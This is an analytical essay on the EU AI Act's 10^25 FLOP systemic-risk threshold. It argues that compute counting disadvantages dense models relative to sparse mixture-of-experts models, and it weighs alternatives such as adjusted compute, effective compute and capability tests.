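The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. (A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold ten times higher.)

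The EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP treats sparse and dense models alike in that it applies the same counting rule to both, but it falls at a different level of capability for each. The compute multiplier measures this difference. If the multiplier is between 2 and 7, a sparse model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as a dense one trained with 2 to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A sparse model would need only 1.4 to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match a dense model right at the threshold.

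DeepSeek-V3 may fall into this gap. Its training compute was a third of the threshold, while Llama 3.1 405B's was almost four times the threshold. If the multiplier is about 4, an equally capable dense model built with DeepSeek's data and methods would exceed the threshold, and the presumption would apply to it. If the multiplier is below 3, that dense model would also fall below the threshold.

### How the Commission counts operations

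The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should estimate training compute. They are not binding, but they set out the interpretation of the AI Act that the Commission enforces, with fines from 2 August 2026. The guidelines describe two methods, but a developer may use any method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30%.

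One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the average share of that speed the chips achieved. The other method uses the architecture to count the operations in one combined forward and backward pass, then multiplies that count by the number of forward passes in training.

The guidelines also give the common shortcut of six operations per parameter per token, using the total parameter count. But they limit it to some large dense models and never mention MoE. A sparse model therefore falls under the general formula, which in effect counts active parameters.

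*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, states explicitly that only active parameters should count. The guidelines would be clearer if they did too. Mistakenly counting total parameters would put DeepSeek-V3 at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold.

The hardware method avoids that mistake only if the developer measures utilization. In its worked examples, the Commission assumes chips run at 50% of their peak speed. For DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours, that assumption gives 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the chip's 16-bit peak and 9.9 × 10²⁴ with its 8-bit peak. The second figure is three times the estimate from active parameters and just below the threshold. Sparse models often run at lower utilization than dense ones, so an assumed value is more likely to overstate their compute.

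The guidelines settle some of the differences in counting that make FLOP figures hard to compare. Under them, developers leave out recomputation and count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. They include the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train a larger model whose outputs a smaller one learns to imitate.

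A footnote appears to misstate when the shortcut works for a dense model. It requires the parameter count to be well above a twelfth of the context length in tokens, which is true of any real language model. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the model's width must be well above a twelfth of the context length. Developers training on long texts need the fuller count, particularly for sparse models.

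The guidelines and the outside study count compute differently for sparse models built from existing ones. Suppose a developer trains ten dense models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and uses them to initialize the experts of one MoE model. The Commission includes the compute used to train all the weights that go into a model, so the total starts at 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP, because they think such combinations mostly reuse abilities the original models already had. This tenfold difference is larger than most estimates of the sparsity multiplier.

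### Exceptions above and below the threshold

A developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model is an exception because it lacks "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must provide the evidence, which can include benchmark results or forecasts from scaling laws. The Commission strongly advises adding any other details that affect capability, such as the architecture and the number of parameters.

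A dense model just over the threshold could have a good case, since sparse models with a half to a seventh of its compute would be about as capable. But the Commission says it will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so the raw FLOP count still matters at this stage.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, list them:

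- the number of parameters
- the quality and quantity of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the kinds of input and output
- the model's capabilities
- its reach in the EU market, presumed to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

This route suits capable sparse models well. A sparse model has more parameters than a dense one trained with the same compute, and a capability test need not depend on the architecture.

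Even if both procedures work, equally capable models can come under the rules at different times. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. For a model below the threshold, designation takes effect only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision, and most evidence of capability appears after training. According to Erben and colleagues, a leading training run usually takes two to four months. A dense model above the threshold could therefore be under the rules for months before an equally capable sparse model below the threshold is designated.

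### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds by arguing that the thresholds do not need to measure risk precisely. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They would therefore use compute only to select models for closer examination. The precautions a developer has to take would then depend on the results of evaluations. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users.

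The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, takes much the same position. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes compute thresholds as an initial filter at best, and warns that they can miss small models with harmful capabilities and overwhelm evaluators with large harmless ones.

Using a FLOP threshold only as a filter for further testing is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds are crude, but it works less well for the bias against dense models. A harmless model above the threshold takes up some testing time, while a dangerous one below it may not be tested at all. A FLOP threshold risks missing dangerous sparse models because they need less compute than dense models to reach the same capability. To catch every model as capable as a dense one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, a regulator would have to set the threshold where sparse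 models reach that level. If sparse models need a quarter of the compute, that is 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the filter would then also catch many weaker dense models.

Regulators may not have the staff for that. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's current threshold by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Ranking by FLOP is good enough for this if the models near the top have similar designs. If they don't, a very sparse model could be among the most capable in the world without ranking in the top 20 by compute.

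In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024), who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, argues that compute thresholds are likely to fail altogether because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. As evidence, she cites small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM with 4.5% of its parameters. She adds that governments have never explained why they chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP rather than some other number.

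These comparisons use model size, so they overstate how badly FLOP predicts capability. Size is a poor stand-in for training compute because developers often train small models on far more tokens. But all four models are dense, so the problem Hooker describes would exist without MoE, and sparsity adds to it.

She recommends a threshold that moves automatically to a fixed percentile of the models released each year, and an index of several measures instead of compute alone. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers that draws on her essay, also recommends clearer rules on counting FLOP. Only the index could correct for architecture. A moving percentile of compute would stop the threshold from going out of date, but it would leave a sparse and a dense model released in the same year as far apart in compute as before.

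Erben and colleagues reply that the Act already covers small but capable models, because the Commission can designate them. The Commission does have that legal power, but to use it, it must find such models without a notification from the developer.

### How large the bias is

Sparsity is one of several factors that affect how much capability a model gains per FLOP. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, a rate within the range of published estimates. A sparsity multiplier of 2 then equals about 8 months of progress, and a multiplier of 7 about 21 months. Two dense models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP two years apart would differ more in capability than a sparse and a dense model trained with that much compute at the same time.

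The gap also closes quickly as developers scale up. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At fourfold a year, a developer's training compute doubles in 6 months and grows sevenfold in 17 months.

Data and tuning can matter as much as sparsity. The dense models Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5-72B perform about equally well, but Llama is far above the threshold and Qwen is below it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, can help as much as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times.

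The comparison with yearly progress is imperfect because sparsity is itself an algorithmic improvement, so the yearly rate already includes part of its effect. The Act also lets the Commission change the threshold as algorithms improve, which can correct for progress that affects all models but not for a bias between a sparse and a dense model released in the same month.

If nearly all frontier models are sparse, the threshold disadvantages few dense models, but it still favors some degrees of sparsity over others. The table applies O'Neill and colleagues' rule, in which the multiplier is the square root of the ratio of total to active parameters, to three sparse designs. The last column shows the compute at which each design would match a dense model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

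| Design | Total ÷ active parameters | Multiplier | Matching compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 11 | 3.3 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18 | 4.3 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 31 | 5.6 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |

The multiplier differs by a factor of 1.7 between the least sparse and the sparsest designs, which equals about 6 months of progress at the threefold rate. Tian and colleagues' formula gives larger differences. At 10²² FLOP, the multiplier is twice as large for a model with one in 32 experts active as for a model with one in eight active. If their multiplier keeps rising with compute, raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would also widen the gap between sparser and denser designs.

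The bias may also depend on the kind of danger. Several studies found a larger multiplier for recalling facts than for mathematics. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, a FLOP count would understate a sparse model's knowledge of pathogens by more than its ability to plan a long cyberattack. None of the studies discussed here measured a multiplier on tests of dangerous capabilities.

### Alternatives to a FLOP count

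Someone has to be able to measure and check any replacement for training compute, ideally before training begins.

| Measure | What to measure | Baseline | When it is known | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Operations used in training | None | Before training | A regulator, with records from the developer or its cloud provider |
| Total parameters | Number of weights | None | Before training | Anyone, if the weights are public; otherwise a regulator with the developer's documents |
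| Effective compute | Loss or test scores | A curve fitted to reference models | After training | Evaluators with access to the model and the curve |
| Capability tests | Scores on chosen tasks | The leading models, or a fixed score | After training | Evaluators with access to the model |

Erben and colleagues also suggest checking reported FLOP by investigating models that perform unusually well for their compute. Without an adjustment for architecture, this check would cast suspicion on sparse models whose developers had reported correctly. It would also be imprecise for dense models, because models differ widely in efficiency for other reasons.

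Heim and Koessler note that MoE can greatly change the number of parameters without necessarily making a model more capable. By the square-root rule, a count based on DeepSeek-V3's total parameters is too high by a factor of about 4.3, and one based on its active parameters is too low by the same factor. A limit on total parameters alone would also ignore how much text the model was trained on.

The symmetry points to a compromise that uses both numbers:

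adjusted compute = 6 × √(active × total) × D

D is again the number of training tokens. For a dense model, the formula gives the ordinary estimate. For DeepSeek-V3, it gives 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. The developer knows all three inputs before training. A regulator could check active parameters and tokens against hardware records, but would need the developer's documents to confirm a closed model's total parameter count.

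O'Neill and colleagues did not propose their formula for this purpose. The evidence for it is thin and comes from models well below the threshold. Errors of up to about 40%, as in the earlier comparisons, would still be much smaller than the error from ignoring a multiplier of 4, so the formula might be useful for deciding which models below the threshold to examine more closely. But it is too uncertain to be the legal test, since Tian and colleagues' formula gives DeepSeek-V3 a multiplier nearly three times as large.

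**Effective compute** is the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without the algorithmic improvements. If the baseline is a family of dense models, effective compute includes the sparsity multiplier by definition, along with the effects of better data and training methods. A developer that switched to a sparse design with a multiplier of 4 would report four times the effective compute for the same number of operations.

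Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now. Researchers have not agreed on which performance measure to use or at what stage of training to apply it, and outsiders would need information that developers regard as confidential. Heim and Koessler also say that if the measure is loss, effective compute tracks risk only as well as training compute does. That seems too pessimistic for comparisons between architectures, because loss reflects the benefit of sparsity, which a FLOP count does not capture.

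The dense baseline is a bigger obstacle. Placing a sparse model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and a multiplier of 4 requires a dense reference curve that extends to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10²⁵ operations, a dense training run of that size would cost about $28 million, and someone would have to repeat it whenever the reference data or methods changed. By Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, an error of 0.01 in the loss at that scale would change the estimated dense-equivalent compute by about half. Models from different developers would also have to be tested on the same text, and any model trained on that text would look better than it was.

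A company can manage this more easily because it can use its own earlier models as a baseline and knows how it trained them. Heim and Koessler point to safety policies, published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2023 and 2024, that use effective compute to help decide when to retest a model. All three companies have since revised their policies, so the early versions show that the companies considered the measure workable but may not reflect current practice. Scheduling tests also requires less accuracy than deciding whether a law applies.

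Capability tests measure what regulators care about, and the same score can mean the same thing for sparse and dense models. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities already provides a baseline, the most advanced models of the day. But Heim and Koessler stress that small changes in the prompt can change the results, and that failing a test does not prove a model lacks the ability. Erben and colleagues would reduce the noise by combining many benchmarks into one score, as Ruan and colleagues did. A combined score helps with ranking models but can hide a gap between knowledge and reasoning.

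Testers must also decide how much inference compute, the arithmetic a model uses when it answers, to allow each model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that with enough inference compute, a model below a training threshold could become as powerful as models above it. For the same inference compute, a sparse model can write several times as much as an equally capable dense model. A test that allows both models the same number of tokens ignores that advantage, while one that allows them the same compute gives the sparse model more attempts or longer answers. Allowing the same compute is closer to what a user with a fixed budget could do with each model.

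Cost is the main argument for keeping some compute threshold even if regulators ultimately rely on capability tests. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without one, startups would have to pay to test models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. A regulator who accepts that argument still has to decide how much compute should trigger the tests, and the right amount is lower for a sparse model than for a dense one.
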